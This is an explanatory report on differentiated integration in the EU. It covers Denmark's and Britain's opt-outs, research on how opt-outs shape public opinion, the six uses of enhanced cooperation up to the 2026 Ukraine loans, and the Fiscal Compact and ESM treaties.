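Denmark's justice exemption became more restrictive as the EU began to govern police cooperation through ordinary legislation instead of unanimous decisions. Denmark tried to limit the effect through parallel agreements, treaties that extend particular EU laws to Denmark. It asked for six in the early 2000s and obtained four. Two concerned asylum, covering the rules on which state handles a claim and the fingerprint database that supports them. The others covered court jurisdiction in civil cases and the delivery of legal documents between countries. The Commission regarded such agreements as exceptional and refused the requests on insolvency and family law. Denmark must accept the Court of Justice's rulings on the agreements and has no vote on changes to the laws they cover. If it refuses to apply a change to the civil jurisdiction rules, for example,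 that agreement ends.

After the 2015 referendum, Denmark negotiated a further agreement to stay connected to Europol when new legislation for the agency took effect in 2017. Danish police have no direct access to Europol's databases and must instead contact a Danish-speaking employee at the agency. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who negotiated the agreement as prime minister, recalled in an interview that he knew even then that it might "rust" as policing became more digital, as reported in B.T.'s *Regeringen åbner for afstemning om retsforbeholdet* (2026).

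In that June 2026 interview, Løkke, now foreign minister, raised the possibility of another referendum. The new four-party government had promised to examine whether the Europol agreement was sufficient, and he said this could logically lead to a vote. On 12 August, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen told parliament that the government had no plans for a referendum, according to B.T.'s *Mette F.: Vi har ingen planer om folkeafstemning om retsforbeholdet* (2026). She also promised to do nothing that could weaken Danish control over immigration.

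Denmark still has two exemptions with practical effects, from the euro and from justice policy. Its citizenship exemption has had little meaning since the Amsterdam Treaty stated that EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship in any member state.

### Britain's exemptions

Britain negotiated its main exemptions before it agreed to the treaties. At Maastricht in December 1991, Prime Minister John Major obtained the right to stay out of the single currency unless a British government and parliament decided to join. He also kept Britain out of the Social Chapter, an agreement on workers' rights that the other eleven member states adopted. Tony Blair's government gave up the Social Chapter exemption after winning the 1997 election. In the Amsterdam Treaty that year, however, Blair obtained the right to keep border checks and to choose which new measures on asylum, immigration and civil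 law Britain would join. The Lisbon Treaty later extended this choice to new measures on policing and criminal law.

Governments had adopted older police and criminal justice measures when the Commission could not take a state to court for breaking them. The Lisbon Treaty would give the Commission that power from 1 December 2014. The treaty let Britain withdraw before then, but only from all the older measures at once. Britain could then apply to rejoin individual measures, subject to approval by the Commission or, for Schengen measures, by the Council.

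Britain gave notice in July 2013 that it would withdraw from about 130 measures. On the day this took effect, it rejoined 35 of them, including Europol and the European Arrest Warrant, which speeds up the transfer of suspects between countries. Many of the others were obsolete or little used, so cooperation changed much less than one would expect from the number of measures dropped.

Unlike the Danes, British voters never had a referendum on a particular opt-out. Denmark held nine referendums on European questions between 1972 and 2022. Britain held one on membership in 1975, when 67% voted to stay, and no other on Europe until 2016. Blair promised a referendum before Britain could adopt the euro and another on the proposed European constitution, but neither took place. Parliament ratified the Lisbon Treaty, which kept much of the failed constitution, without a referendum.

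### The settlement of 2016

In January 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron promised to renegotiate Britain's terms of EU membership and then hold a referendum on whether to stay. He was under pressure from his own MPs and from the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted to leave the EU. The Conservatives won a majority in 2015, and Cameron and the other EU leaders agreed on a settlement in February 2016.

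The settlement combined a new exemption with assurances about existing ones. A future treaty would state that the goal of "ever closer union" did not apply to Britain. States outside the euro would not have to pay for euro rescues, and any of them could ask for further discussion of a financial measure that worried it, but could not veto it. Britain wanted these protections because its exemption from the euro could not prevent euro members, who by then had enough votes for a qualified majority, from making rules for all member states. The disputes over lending to Greece and clearing in London had illustrated this risk.

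On immigration, the settlement let Britain limit in-work benefits for each newly arrived EU worker for up to four years, and apply this limit to new arrivals for seven years. It did not let Britain cap the number of workers, because the other governments regarded free movement as part of the single market.

The leaders used a separate decision, as they had for Denmark in 1992, but the British terms would take effect only if voters chose to stay. On 23 June 2016, 51.9% voted to leave, and the settlement lapsed.

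The Danish package matched voters' complaints better than the British one did. It exempted Denmark from the currency, defence and justice policies that Danish voters had just been arguing about. Britain already had exemptions from the euro and Schengen, and many British voters now objected to free movement and the authority of EU law in general. In Michael Ashcroft's poll of more than 12,000 people on referendum day, 49% of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about Britain should be made in Britain. Another 33% chose control over immigration and borders. A further exemption could not have satisfied the first group without undoing most of what membership involves.

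### What opt-outs do to public opinion

Malang and Schraff (2024), in *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus*, tested two predictions across the EU. The first was that citizens react like a thermostat, wanting faster integration after their country has slowed down. The second was that an opt-out makes opposition to integration seem normal and creates demand for more opt-outs.

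Malang and Schraff combined the treaty exemptions in EUDIFF1 with Eurobarometer surveys, which the Commission runs in every member state, from 1994 to 2018. They left out exemptions that came with a country's accession, many of which the older members had imposed. One survey question asked how fast people would like "building Europe" to go, from 1 for standing still to 7 for as fast as possible. After filling gaps in the data, they had 565 observations, each covering one country in one year.

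They compared each country that obtained a new treaty exemption with countries that had obtained none that year or in the previous three. They chose comparison countries with similar earlier public opinion and similar values on 11 other measures, including economic performance and trust in the EU. For country *i*, with a new exemption in year *t*, the estimated effect *k* years later is

(*Y*ᵢ,ₜ₊ₖ − *Y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁) − average of (*Y*ⱼ,ₜ₊ₖ − *Y*ⱼ,ₜ₋₁)

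where *Y* is the average desired speed and *j* stands for the comparison countries. If desired speed fell from 4.80 to 4.60 in the country with the exemption and from 4.80 to 4.73 in the others, the effect would be −0.13.

Malang and Schraff found the same average fall. It was statistically significant for two years. After that, the estimates remained negative but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Support for the EU in party manifestos also fell. The results contradict the thermostat prediction and fit the idea that exemptions create demand for more.

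A fall of 0.13 on a seven-point scale is small, although it equals a quarter of the standard deviation across the observations. The lowest answer on the scale means integration should stand still, so the question does not measure support for leaving. It also does not specify whether "Europe" means the whole EU or the respondent's own country within it. Exemptions had no detectable effect on how fast people thought integration was already going, so people may not have noticed them.

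The data have other weaknesses. About 30% of the survey values were missing for the older members and 45% for the newer ones. When Malang and Schraff used a more cautious method to fill the gaps for the older members, the immediate fall was larger but disappeared sooner. The party measure changes only when a country holds an election, so it measures short-term effects poorly.

The study also treats all voluntary exemptions alike, including the temporary limits that older members put on workers from new members in 2004, which are quite different from keeping a national currency. Because matching requires three earlier years of data, the original British and Danish exemptions probably contributed little or nothing to the result. A heated national argument over a treaty could also both produce an exemption and make people want slower integration, and matching would only partly correct for this.

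Malang and Schraff's own data make it less convincing to call Brexit "an extreme but telling case" of their argument, as they do. Britain had new exemptions in nine of the years studied, Denmark in eight and Sweden in seven, yet Danes and Swedes came to want faster integration over the whole period. Support for integration can therefore fall briefly after each exemption and still grow over time.

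The 2015 Danish referendum provides evidence of a different effect. It took place while Eurobarometer interviewers were in the field, and *Does differentiated integration improve the democratic legitimacy of the European Union* (Schimmelfennig and Schraff, 2020) compares people who answered before and after it. The paper uses a question on whether respondents felt that their voice counted in the EU, which is related to satisfaction with democracy but distinct from it. The average rose by 0.35 points on a four-point scale. Supporters of Eurosceptic fringe parties accounted for most of the change, while supporters of mainstream parties, most of whom had lost the vote, did not change significantly. Danes' views of their influence in national politics did not change, nor did other Europeans' views of their influence in the EU.

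This finding covers one vote and a short period, but it is compatible with Malang and Schraff's, because someone can want slower integration and still feel that the EU listens. Vergioglou and Hegewald (2023) studied more cases in *From causes to consequences*, comparing each country with a weighted combination of others where public opinion had previously followed a similar course. According to Malang and Schraff's summary, the EU's image improved when a country obtained an exemption that its public wanted or entered a policy from which others had excluded it. The EU's image worsened considerably when Romania and Bulgaria had to stay out of Schengen, and when the Czech Republic could not obtain an exemption from the EU's charter of rights.

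Winzen and Schimmelfennig, in *National Differentiation Experience and Citizen Support for Differentiated Integration*, found that people judged a multi-speed Europe, in which exemptions are temporary, more critically than one with durable treaty opt-outs. They suggest that citizens of countries with opt-outs fear losing them, while citizens of newer members associate temporary differences with the restrictions that older members imposed on their countries. A Danish voter who wants to keep the krone may object to a temporary exemption mainly because its goal is for all members to adopt the euro eventually.

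Public attitudes toward an exemption depend on its effects as well as its duration. In a survey of eight member states, Schuessler and De Vries found that people judged differentiation partly by its effect on the European project and partly by whether it protected national autonomy. Views on autonomy differed substantially between countries, so an exemption that reassures one public may mean little to another.

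### Containment in Denmark, exit from Britain

The argument that opt-outs contained opposition in Denmark rests mainly on events in 1992 and 1993. The opt-outs persuaded a party that had opposed the Maastricht Treaty to support it, and in May 1993 voters approved the treaty they had rejected eleven months earlier. Afterwards, Danes who disliked further integration could vote against the euro or common justice laws without voting to leave. The People's Movement against the EU, which wanted Denmark to leave, lost its last seat in the European Parliament in 2019 after holding at least one for forty years.

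This argument is weaker if few Danes would have chosen to leave anyway. The Danish exemptions also had drawbacks, such as slower access to police data, and they were hard to give up even when most of parliament wanted to. Still, the Danish public accepted those drawbacks, and the EU was able to go ahead with the euro.

In Britain, exemptions may have made membership look like a list of terms that a determined government could always improve. Ministers of both main parties presented them as victories over Brussels and seldom defended the policies that Britain did join. The 2014 withdrawal also gave British politicians a model for leaving everything and then rejoining the useful parts, which resembles what many Leave campaigners promised for the EU as a whole. The exemptions also made exit easier, because Britain had no new currency to introduce and already checked passports at its borders.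 Staying out of the euro created another grievance, because Britain feared that euro members would outvote it, and Cameron had to address this in 2016.

But British politicians treated membership as negotiable long before the first of these exemptions. Harold Wilson's government renegotiated the terms of entry before the 1975 referendum, and Labour's 1983 manifesto promised to take Britain out of the Community. A change of government could also reverse an exemption, as happened when Blair gave up the one from the Social Chapter.

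Immigration is stronger evidence against the idea that exemptions caused Brexit. In 2004 Britain, with Ireland and Sweden, chose not to restrict workers from the new EU member states, although the accession treaty allowed restrictions. Far more people came than the British government had expected, and UKIP made free movement central to its campaign. Britain might have had less opposition to the EU if it had used that temporary exemption. Denmark used it in a milder form by requiring work permits.

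In *To be in, or to be out*, Sørensen (2015) took Denmark's no vote in December 2015 as a warning to Britain's campaign to stay in the EU, because if voters would not accept even a limited change in their country's relationship with the EU, a referendum on membership would be very hard to win. But a no vote preserved the status quo in Denmark, whereas in Britain a vote to remain would do so.

The Danish and British cases show that exemptions neither always lead to exit nor always prevent it. It is hard to estimate from these two cases how much exemptions change the risk, because Eurosceptic countries are more likely both to ask for exemptions and to consider leaving. Without an opt-out from the euro, Britain might also have left sooner, or it might have vetoed the Maastricht Treaty and blocked the common currency.

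Before Brexit, Britain, Denmark and Ireland were the only three of the EU's 28 members with lasting exemptions from justice policy. Only Britain has left the EU. If every member had been equally likely to leave, the chance that the one leaver would come from this group was 3 in 28, or about 11%. Britain's exit is therefore weak evidence of a link between exemptions and leaving, even before allowing for the country's older doubts about membership.

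Ireland's case helps to distinguish the effects of an exemption from those of the hostility that often precedes one. Ireland stayed out of Schengen mainly to preserve free travel with Britain, and it has used the euro since 1999. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, then approved both in second votes after the other EU governments gave assurances on matters such as military neutrality. These assurances exempted Ireland from almost nothing, but they answered enough objections to change the result. Leaving the EU never became a major cause in Irish politics, and in 2024, after Britain had left, Ireland chose to join most of the EU's new asylum and migration laws. Nearly three decades with an exemption evidently did not turn the Irish against the EU, but Ireland is a much easier case than Britain because its exemption did not begin with opposition to integration.

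## Enhanced cooperation and why it is rarely used

Enhanced cooperation lets willing states legislate among themselves instead of granting opt-outs to reluctant ones. The procedure has existed since the Amsterdam Treaty took effect in 1999, but governments did not use it until 2010. By December 2026 they had used it six times.

### From deadlock to law

Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union contains the main conditions for enhanced cooperation, and Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contain the details. The usual sequence is as follows.

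1. The Council fails to agree on a law for all members. It must establish that the EU as a whole cannot reach the objective "within a reasonable period", which makes the procedure a last resort.
2. At least nine states send the Commission a request setting out the scope and aims of their cooperation. The subject cannot be one on which only the EU may legislate, such as customs duties.
3. The Commission decides whether to propose authorisation. If it declines, it must give its reasons, and the request goes no further.
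4. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent.
5. The Council authorises the group, normally by a qualified majority of all members, including those that will stay out. In foreign policy it must be unanimous.
6. The Commission proposes the law itself. The usual legislative procedure for the subject then applies, except that only the participating governments vote in the Council.
7. Other states may join at any time. The Commission normally has four months to confirm that a newcomer meets the conditions.

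Participating countries pay all the costs of enhanced cooperation except the EU institutions' administrative costs, unless all 27 governments agree otherwise (Bissinger, Kreilinger and Lewander, 2026, *EU Foreign Policy via Enhanced Cooperation*). Laws adopted this way must not undermine the single market or discriminate in trade between members. Countries that join the EU later must accept the Schengen rules, but they do not have to accept these laws.

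The minimum of nine member states also prevents the largest from using enhanced cooperation alone. Philippart, a Commission official who favours wider use of the procedure, points out in *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’* that the six large states now meeting as an informal group would need three smaller partners.

### Six uses in sixteen years

| Subject | Participants | Main dates | Result by December 2026 |
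|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's law governs a cross-border divorce | 14 at first, later 17 | Authorised July 2010, adopted December 2010 | In use since June 2012 |
| Unitary patent, a single patent for many states | 25 at first; Italy joined in 2015 and Britain later left | Authorised March 2011, adopted December 2012 | Available since June 2023 |
| Financial transaction tax | 11 at first, later 10 | Authorised January 2013 | Never adopted; the Commission withdrew its proposal in October 2026 |
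| Property of international couples | 18 at first | Authorised and adopted June 2016 | In use since January 2019 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget | 20 at first, 24 by the end of 2024 | Adopted October 2017 | Working since June 2021 |
| €90 billion loan to Ukraine | 24 | Authorised January 2026, adopted February 2026 | Paying out since a unanimous budget change in April 2026 |

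Böttner (2022) counts the first five and treats PESCO, the EU's defence arrangement, as a separate instrument. The prosecutor's office followed a special treaty route that allows nine states to go ahead without a separate Council vote to authorise them, once the heads of government have failed to agree.

The number of participants can overstate what a group has achieved. The unitary patent needed a common court, set up by a separate treaty that took ten years to ratify. Poland belongs to the patent group but has not signed that treaty, so unitary patents have no effect there.

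### Majority voting and easier exemptions

Six cases of enhanced cooperation are too few for a statistical test, and there had been only three when Kroll and Leuffen published *Enhanced cooperation in practice* in 2015. But the individual cases fit some explanations of the procedure's rarity better than others.

Most EU laws need only a qualified majority. If supporters have one, they can bind the dissenters and do not need enhanced cooperation. Without one, they may be unable to use it, because authorisation also requires a qualified majority. They can get that majority only if some governments that oppose the law object only to being bound by it themselves. Enhanced cooperation is therefore useful mainly where the treaties require unanimity. The first five uses all involved such a requirement, which applied to family law, taxation, the prosecutor's office and the choice of languages for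 the patent.

Governments can also deal with one or two dissenters more simply by exempting them in the law itself. Duttle and colleagues counted hundreds of acts with such exemptions by the end of 2012, when enhanced cooperation had produced laws on only two subjects.

The Jacques Delors Institute (2017) suggested that the procedure's many legal and political preconditions might explain its rarity. The timing partly supports this. Nobody used the procedure in its first ten years, but the Council authorised three groups within about three years of the Lisbon Treaty, which had simplified it. However, governments started only two more in the following twelve years, under the same rules. The steps are also quick when governments agree on the content. The law on couples' property took about two weeks from authorisation to adoption. Procedural difficulty therefore explains the long delay before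 the first use better than it explains the few uses since.

### The last-resort rule and the patent case

Governments had negotiated over a common patent for years before the Council authorised a smaller group to proceed. The main obstacle was language, as Spain and Italy objected to the plan to grant patents in English, French or German. They then asked the Court of Justice of the EU to annul the authorisation (cases C-274/11 and C-295/11), arguing that the other governments were using the procedure to avoid the unanimity requirement and exclude them, and that negotiations among all the members were not over.

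The Court dismissed both cases in April 2013. It held that states may use enhanced cooperation in fields that require unanimity, and that it does not matter why the members failed to agree. On the last-resort rule, it reasoned that the Council was best placed to judge whether a wider agreement was still possible. The judges therefore checked only whether the Council had examined the question carefully and given adequate reasons.

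Szwarc, a legal scholar who criticised the judgment, wrote that judicial control of enhanced cooperation has so far been illusory. This is fair, because the last-resort rule does little to restrict the Council. But a strict test would have let a single government prolong negotiations indefinitely, which is the problem the procedure was meant to solve.

The Ukraine loan went further, with talks among all 27 states lasting only 16 days. The Commission presented its proposals on 3 December 2025, and on 19 December the governments' ambassadors declared that agreement among all of them was impossible within a reasonable period. The Council's reason was that Ukraine needed the money by the second quarter of 2026. If 16 days of talks can satisfy the last-resort rule, the rule is unlikely to explain why states use enhanced cooperation so rarely.

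### Benefits that leak, and the tax that failed

Kölliker's theory predicts that a smaller group will struggle when outsiders gain from its restraint. The financial transaction tax is a good test. Eleven states wanted to tax trades in shares, bonds and derivatives, but banks could move some of this trading to London or Luxembourg, which were outside the group. The Commission therefore proposed in February 2013 to tax any trade involving a party from a participating state, wherever the trade took place. This would have made the tax harder to avoid, but also extended it to firms in non-participating countries. That September the Council's lawyers concluded that the proposal exceeded the participants' power to tax.

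Britain challenged the authorisation in court and lost in 2014. The judges dismissed the case because Britain was objecting to features of a tax that the participants had not yet adopted, so they did not decide whether the tax was lawful. Philippart nonetheless counts this among the rulings that rejected strict limits on enhanced cooperation.

The participants never adopted the tax. Enhanced cooperation had removed Britain's veto, but because the subject was taxation, each of the eleven participating governments still had one. In May 2014 ten of them agreed to aim for a narrower tax on shares and some derivatives by 2016, but they could not agree on the details, and Estonia left the group in March 2016. The case fits Kölliker's theory, but disagreement inside the group might have been enough to stop the tax even if trading could not have moved elsewhere.

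The prosecutor's office, by contrast, should encourage outsiders to join. Philippart argues that fraudsters may move to countries where the office has no powers, which gives those countries a reason to join. Four states did so after its creation. But Poland joined in 2024, soon after an election changed its government, and that explains the timing better than fraudsters moving there does.

The patent is a mixed case. Italy joined, but Spain has not. Joining would bring Spain's own territory into the system, but Spanish companies already have much of the benefit because they can obtain unitary patents covering the participating states.

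### Threats that bring holdouts round

Some governments may agree to a law for all members because they expect the others to go ahead without them if they refuse. Philippart gives two examples, the European Arrest Warrant of 2002 and a 2003 directive on energy taxation. If he is right, a count of authorisations understates the procedure's influence, because it omits cases where the threat of using the procedure was enough.

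This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Italy was the last holdout on the arrest warrant, and it gave way in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, when any government would have struggled to obstruct a law against terrorism. The threat failed in every case in the table, since otherwise the law would have covered every member. Neither list alone shows how often threats work.

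In February 2026 EU leaders made such a threat openly. At a retreat on competitiveness, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said a smaller group might go ahead if the members could not agree on certain laws by the end of the year. According to Philippart, they named "EU Inc.", an optional legal form for companies across the EU, and the first phase of a plan to integrate national capital markets. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also called for a coalition of willing states.

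By early December the Council had not authorised enhanced cooperation on either. Leaders had given themselves until the end of the year, so this does not show that the threat failed. But most laws on capital markets need only a qualified majority, as does authorisation, so a minority large enough to block a law could generally block authorisation too. The threat is therefore credible only if some opponents would let the others go ahead.

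### The €90 billion loan and Hungary's veto

The Ukraine loan was the first new use of enhanced cooperation since 2017, and by far the largest financially. Its purpose also differed from that of earlier uses. A law on financial aid to a country outside the EU needs only a qualified majority, and the three states that refused to take part, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, have less than 6% of the EU's population, so the other 24 could have outvoted them. The 24 used enhanced cooperation to exempt the three from the cost because they needed the three states' votes on another matter.

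The EU was to borrow the €90 billion on financial markets, with its budget as the guarantee. The possible losses exceeded the ceilings in the EU's seven-year budget, which can only be raised unanimously. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026) therefore describes a unanimous budget amendment combined with a loan for which only the participants would be liable.

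Non-participants have their budget contributions adjusted so that they do not pay for the loan or any call on the guarantee. A state that joins later must share in calls on the guarantee from then on, even for money lent before it joined. This stops states from waiting until others have taken on the early risk. Participants pay about €3 billion a year in interest, according to LiFO's *Η ΕΕ ενέκρινε το δάνειο ύψους 90 δισ. ευρώ στην Ουκρανία* (2026).

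The first steps were fast. The 24 states sent their request on 20 December 2025, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation* (2025) followed three days later. Parliament consented on 21 January 2026, the Council authorised the cooperation before the end of the month, and the participants adopted the loan on 24 February.

But Hungary blocked the budget amendment. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had promised in December to let the aid go ahead if Hungary did not have to contribute. Libertad Digital's *La UE aprueba 90.000 millones para Ucrania y endurece las sanciones* (2026) reports that during his election campaign he made his consent depend on repairs to the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary through Ukraine and had been damaged by a Russian attack in January. He lost the election on 12 April. Hungary lifted the veto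 on 22 April, after Ukraine announced that the repairs were complete, and the amendment passed the next day.

Final approval came 124 days after the request, and 58 of those days passed after the participants had adopted the loan. Article 327 forbids non-participants to impede a group's work, but the budget amendment was a separate law on which Hungary had a full vote, and the others waited instead of testing in court whether the article applied. Bissinger and colleagues, writing before the veto, concluded that enhanced cooperation had allowed the EU to bypass unanimity. In fact, it had done so only for the loan itself. Hungary had already obtained its exemption but could still hold up the money over an unrelated dispute.

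The loan has since worked as planned. On 4 December 2026 the Commission released another €1.79 billion for drones, ammunition and air defence, according to The Insider's *Еврокомиссия выделила Украине €1,8 млрд на дроны, боеприпасы и ПВО* (2026).

### The proposed €45 billion loan

By November 2026 the first loan no longer looked large enough. Ukraine expected a €70 billion shortfall in 2027, and the Commission proposed lending it another €45 billion, with €25 billion for weapons and €20 billion for civilian needs. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia again refused to take part, and Bulgaria, which had joined the first loan, initially refused too. All four receive more from the EU budget than they pay in, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026).

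Hungary's change of government had ended its veto in April, but the country was still unwilling to pay. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, supported solidarity with a country at war but said that each state should decide how to spend its own money.

In a letter to Costa, Merz said that Germany would not approve the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 unless all 27 states committed to financing Ukraine, according to EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* (2026). Germany is the largest contributor to that budget, and the four reluctant states have much to lose from a delay. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, called the demand blackmail, as other leaders had called Orbán's veto. Like Orbán, Merz was using a veto over one decision to extract agreement on another. His threat is less immediate than it sounds, because the treaty extends the 2027 spending ceilings if governments don't agree on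 a new budget in time.

Bulgaria changed its position at a summit on 26 and 27 November. Prime Minister Rumen Radev offered to contribute to the civilian part but allowed "no money from Bulgaria for weapons", as quoted in Fakti.bg's *Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia refuse to budge on Ukraine loan*. Costa counted Bulgaria among 24 supporters and said its contribution would focus on regions of Ukraine with a Bulgarian minority.

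It is unclear how this would work. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push* explains that the EU would borrow the whole sum as one debt and lend it to Ukraine's national government, which sets its own priorities. The EU could perhaps refund Bulgaria 56% of its share, to match the military part of the loan. But money for schools also frees Ukrainian revenue for weapons, so a refund would reduce Bulgaria's bill without really separating it from the war. Fico objected similarly, calling the civilian option a trick.

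Realitatea's *Slovacia nu va participa la împrumutul UE* reports that he also claimed after the summit that the leaders had accepted enhanced cooperation as the only way to provide the loan, and that Slovakia would save about €14 million a year in interest by staying out. The first claim is one participant's account of a meeting that ended without a decision. Merz was still publicly insisting that all 27 member states take part, and the Commission had drafted the text on that basis.

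The second claim can be used to estimate how much money is at stake. If interest on €45 billion is half that on €90 billion, it comes to about €1.5 billion a year, and Slovakia's €14 million is a little under 1% of that. The same share of the €45 billion, if neither Ukraine nor Russia ever repaid it, would be about €420 million. Even a small state could afford that, so principle and domestic politics probably matter more than the cost.

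The dispute over the second loan fits the prediction that participants gradually leave when outsiders benefit without paying. Non-participants share in whatever security Ukraine's defence provides, and after three states had obtained an exemption, a fourth, Bulgaria, asked for a partial one. But Radev was not yet prime minister when Bulgaria joined the first loan, so the change of leadership alone may explain its request.

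Germany has also proposed a more lasting solution, which would let the EU draw on a reserve in the next budget and release money for Ukraine by qualified majority. The aim is to protect the aid from future vetoes, including one from France if Marine Le Pen wins the presidency in 2027. Italy, Slovakia, Hungary, Czechia and Bulgaria opposed the plan, according to 24hod.sk's *Berlín chce zabezpečiť dlhodobú pomoc EÚ Ukrajine bez hrozby veta* (2026). All 27 states must agree to remove the veto. Leaders were due to discuss the loan and the budget again on 17 and 18 December.

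### The deadlock over parenthood

A proposed law on parenthood looks much more like the earlier uses of enhanced cooperation. In December 2022 the Commission proposed that parenthood established in one member state should be recognised in all the others, including for same-sex couples and for children born through surrogacy. EU law already requires this for free movement, but not for matters such as inheritance or the right to make medical decisions for a child. The Commission estimated that about two million children could be affected. Because the law concerns families, it needs unanimous approval in the Council.

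Germany suggested enhanced cooperation on the recognition of parenthood in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU continues to be divided on recognition of European parenthood*, but the opposing states did not change their position. On 4 December, justice ministers formally recorded that they could not agree, which the Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026) presents as a first step towards cooperation among willing states. Finland feared legal uncertainty, while Slovenia and Romania thought the proposed rules did not sufficiently respect their bans on surrogacy, according to dpa's *Regeln für EU-weite Anerkennung von Elternschaft gescheitert* (2026). Hungary and Poland did not support the rules either.

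The willing states may just reach the minimum of nine. Europa Press' *El reconocimiento de la filiación de parejas LGTBI en la UE* lists France, Belgium and Malta as supporting the compromise text, and Germany, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal as willing to explore a smaller group. Austria and Sweden were open to further talks. But no group had yet sent the Commission a request, and the ministers who were willing to explore the idea had not committed their governments to it.

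If they go ahead, the law will apply only among states that already mostly accept its purpose. A same-sex couple moving with their child from Germany to Poland would gain nothing from it unless Poland joined.

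## The Fiscal Compact and the ESM as treaties among some members

Enhanced cooperation needs approval from a Council majority and cannot go beyond the EU's existing powers. A treaty outside EU law avoids both restrictions. In early 2012, during the euro debt crisis, governments signed two such treaties. The Fiscal Compact requires states to write a balanced budget rule into national law. The other treaty set up the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund that lends to euro states in financial trouble.

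### Why governments went outside EU law

In November 2011 investors were demanding over 7% interest on Italy's ten-year bonds. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, wanted to write stricter budget rules into the EU's own treaties. At a summit that began on 8 December, David Cameron said Britain would agree only in return for safeguards for its financial industry. The other leaders refused, and he vetoed the change. Twelve weeks later, 25 of the 27 members, all but Britain and the Czech Republic, signed the Fiscal Compact. It took effect ten months after signing, whereas the Lisbon Treaty had taken two years.

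The ESM did not result from this dispute, since EU leaders, including Britain's, had already agreed in December 2010 that a permanent rescue fund was needed. The main reason for a separate treaty was money. *The Law as Tool and Constraint of Differentiated Integration* (De Witte, 2019) explains that the EU budget was too small to calm the markets, so participating states had to contribute from their national budgets. The ESM can lend €500 billion, whereas the older EU fund that made the 2015 bridge loan to Greece could lend up to €60 billion.

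### A budget rule and a rescue fund

The Fiscal Compact is the central part of the *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union*. It limits the structural deficit, the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle and one-off items. Each state has its own medium-term target, which may allow a structural deficit of up to 0.5% of GDP, or 1% if its debt is well below 60% of GDP and its long-term risks are low. If a government misses the target by a wide margin, a correction mechanism in national law must start automatically. States had a year to adopt these provisions, preferably in their constitutions.

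If a government thinks another has not properly adopted the budget rule, it can sue in the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine of up to 0.1% of GDP. No government has sued. The Court cannot rule on whether a state then keeps its budget within the limit. The euro states also promised to support the Commission's proposals against any of them that ran an excessive deficit, unless a qualified majority of them objected. The promise has not led to any fines.

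The eight signatories outside the euro could choose which budget and coordination rules to accept. Denmark, Bulgaria and Romania accepted the budget rule. Non-euro states that ratified the treaty could also take part in some discussions at the euro leaders' summits.

ESM members have subscribed €714.7 billion in capital, according to the current *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026). They pay in €81.7 billion of this as cash and guarantee the rest. If the ESM risks missing a payment to its creditors, its managing director can call on the guarantee, and members must then pay within seven days. The guarantee lets the ESM borrow cheaply and lend the money on, usually in return for economic reforms. Spain, Cyprus and Greece have borrowed from it.

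A member's share of the capital depends on its population and economic output, but poorer newcomers pay less for their first twelve years in the euro. Bulgaria joined on 29 June 2026 and subscribed €5.3 billion instead of €8.7 billion, according to the ESM. Voting rights depend on capital share, so the discount also gives Bulgaria fewer votes.

### Ratification by twelve states

The Fiscal Compact needed ratification by only 12 of the 17 euro states, so five could have rejected it without stopping the others. It bound only the states that had ratified it. *The Stability Treaty* (Peers, 2012) noted that five euro states had ratified by mid-September 2012. Finland became the twelfth in December, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 2013.

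A threshold like this removes each state's veto, but it also tempts states to stay outside, since they would still benefit from calmer markets. Gilligan's model left out this temptation. The governments countered it by linking the two treaties. From 1 March 2013, a euro state could get a new ESM loan only if it had ratified the Compact and, once the deadline for adopting the budget rule had passed, had also adopted that rule. In Kölliker's terms, the governments tied a club good, access to loans, to a rule whose benefits outsiders would share anyway.

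Ireland was the clearest test of this link, because it was already relying on rescue loans when it held a referendum on the Compact in May 2012. Earlier Irish no votes had held up the Nice and Lisbon treaties for every member state, but a no vote on the Compact could not have stopped the other states. It would, however, have made Ireland ineligible for new ESM loans. The government made this one of its main arguments, and 60.3% voted yes, though the result does not show how many voters the argument persuaded.

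Making ESM loans conditional on ratifying the Fiscal Compact put less pressure on Germany and the Netherlands, which did not expect to need loans, and did not affect states outside the euro. Croatia joined the Compact in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019, although neither could borrow from the ESM at the time.

The ESM Treaty had a different threshold and could take effect only once states holding 90% of the capital had ratified it. The fund could have started without Malta or Estonia, but Germany, France, Italy and Spain each held more than 10% and could have blocked it. Germany had to wait for a ruling by its constitutional court in September 2012, and the treaty took effect on 27 September, the day Germany ratified it.

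### Which states can block a loan

ESM loans normally require unanimity, although a member can abstain without blocking the decision. If the Commission and the ECB both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the euro area, 85% of the votes cast is enough. Some other decisions need 80%. The table uses the capital shares in force since Bulgaria joined.

| Decision | Majority needed | Share needed to block | Members that can block alone |
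|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan, change in capital, admission of a member | Unanimity of those voting | Any | All 21 |
| Emergency loan | 85% of votes cast | More than 15% | Germany (26.5%), France (19.9%), Italy (17.5%) |
| Choice of managing director, approval of accounts | 80% of votes cast | More than 20% | Germany |

The fourteen smallest members together hold 12.7% of the votes, so two-thirds of the membership could oppose an emergency loan and be unable to block it. Spain and Belgium together hold 15.02%, just enough to block one.

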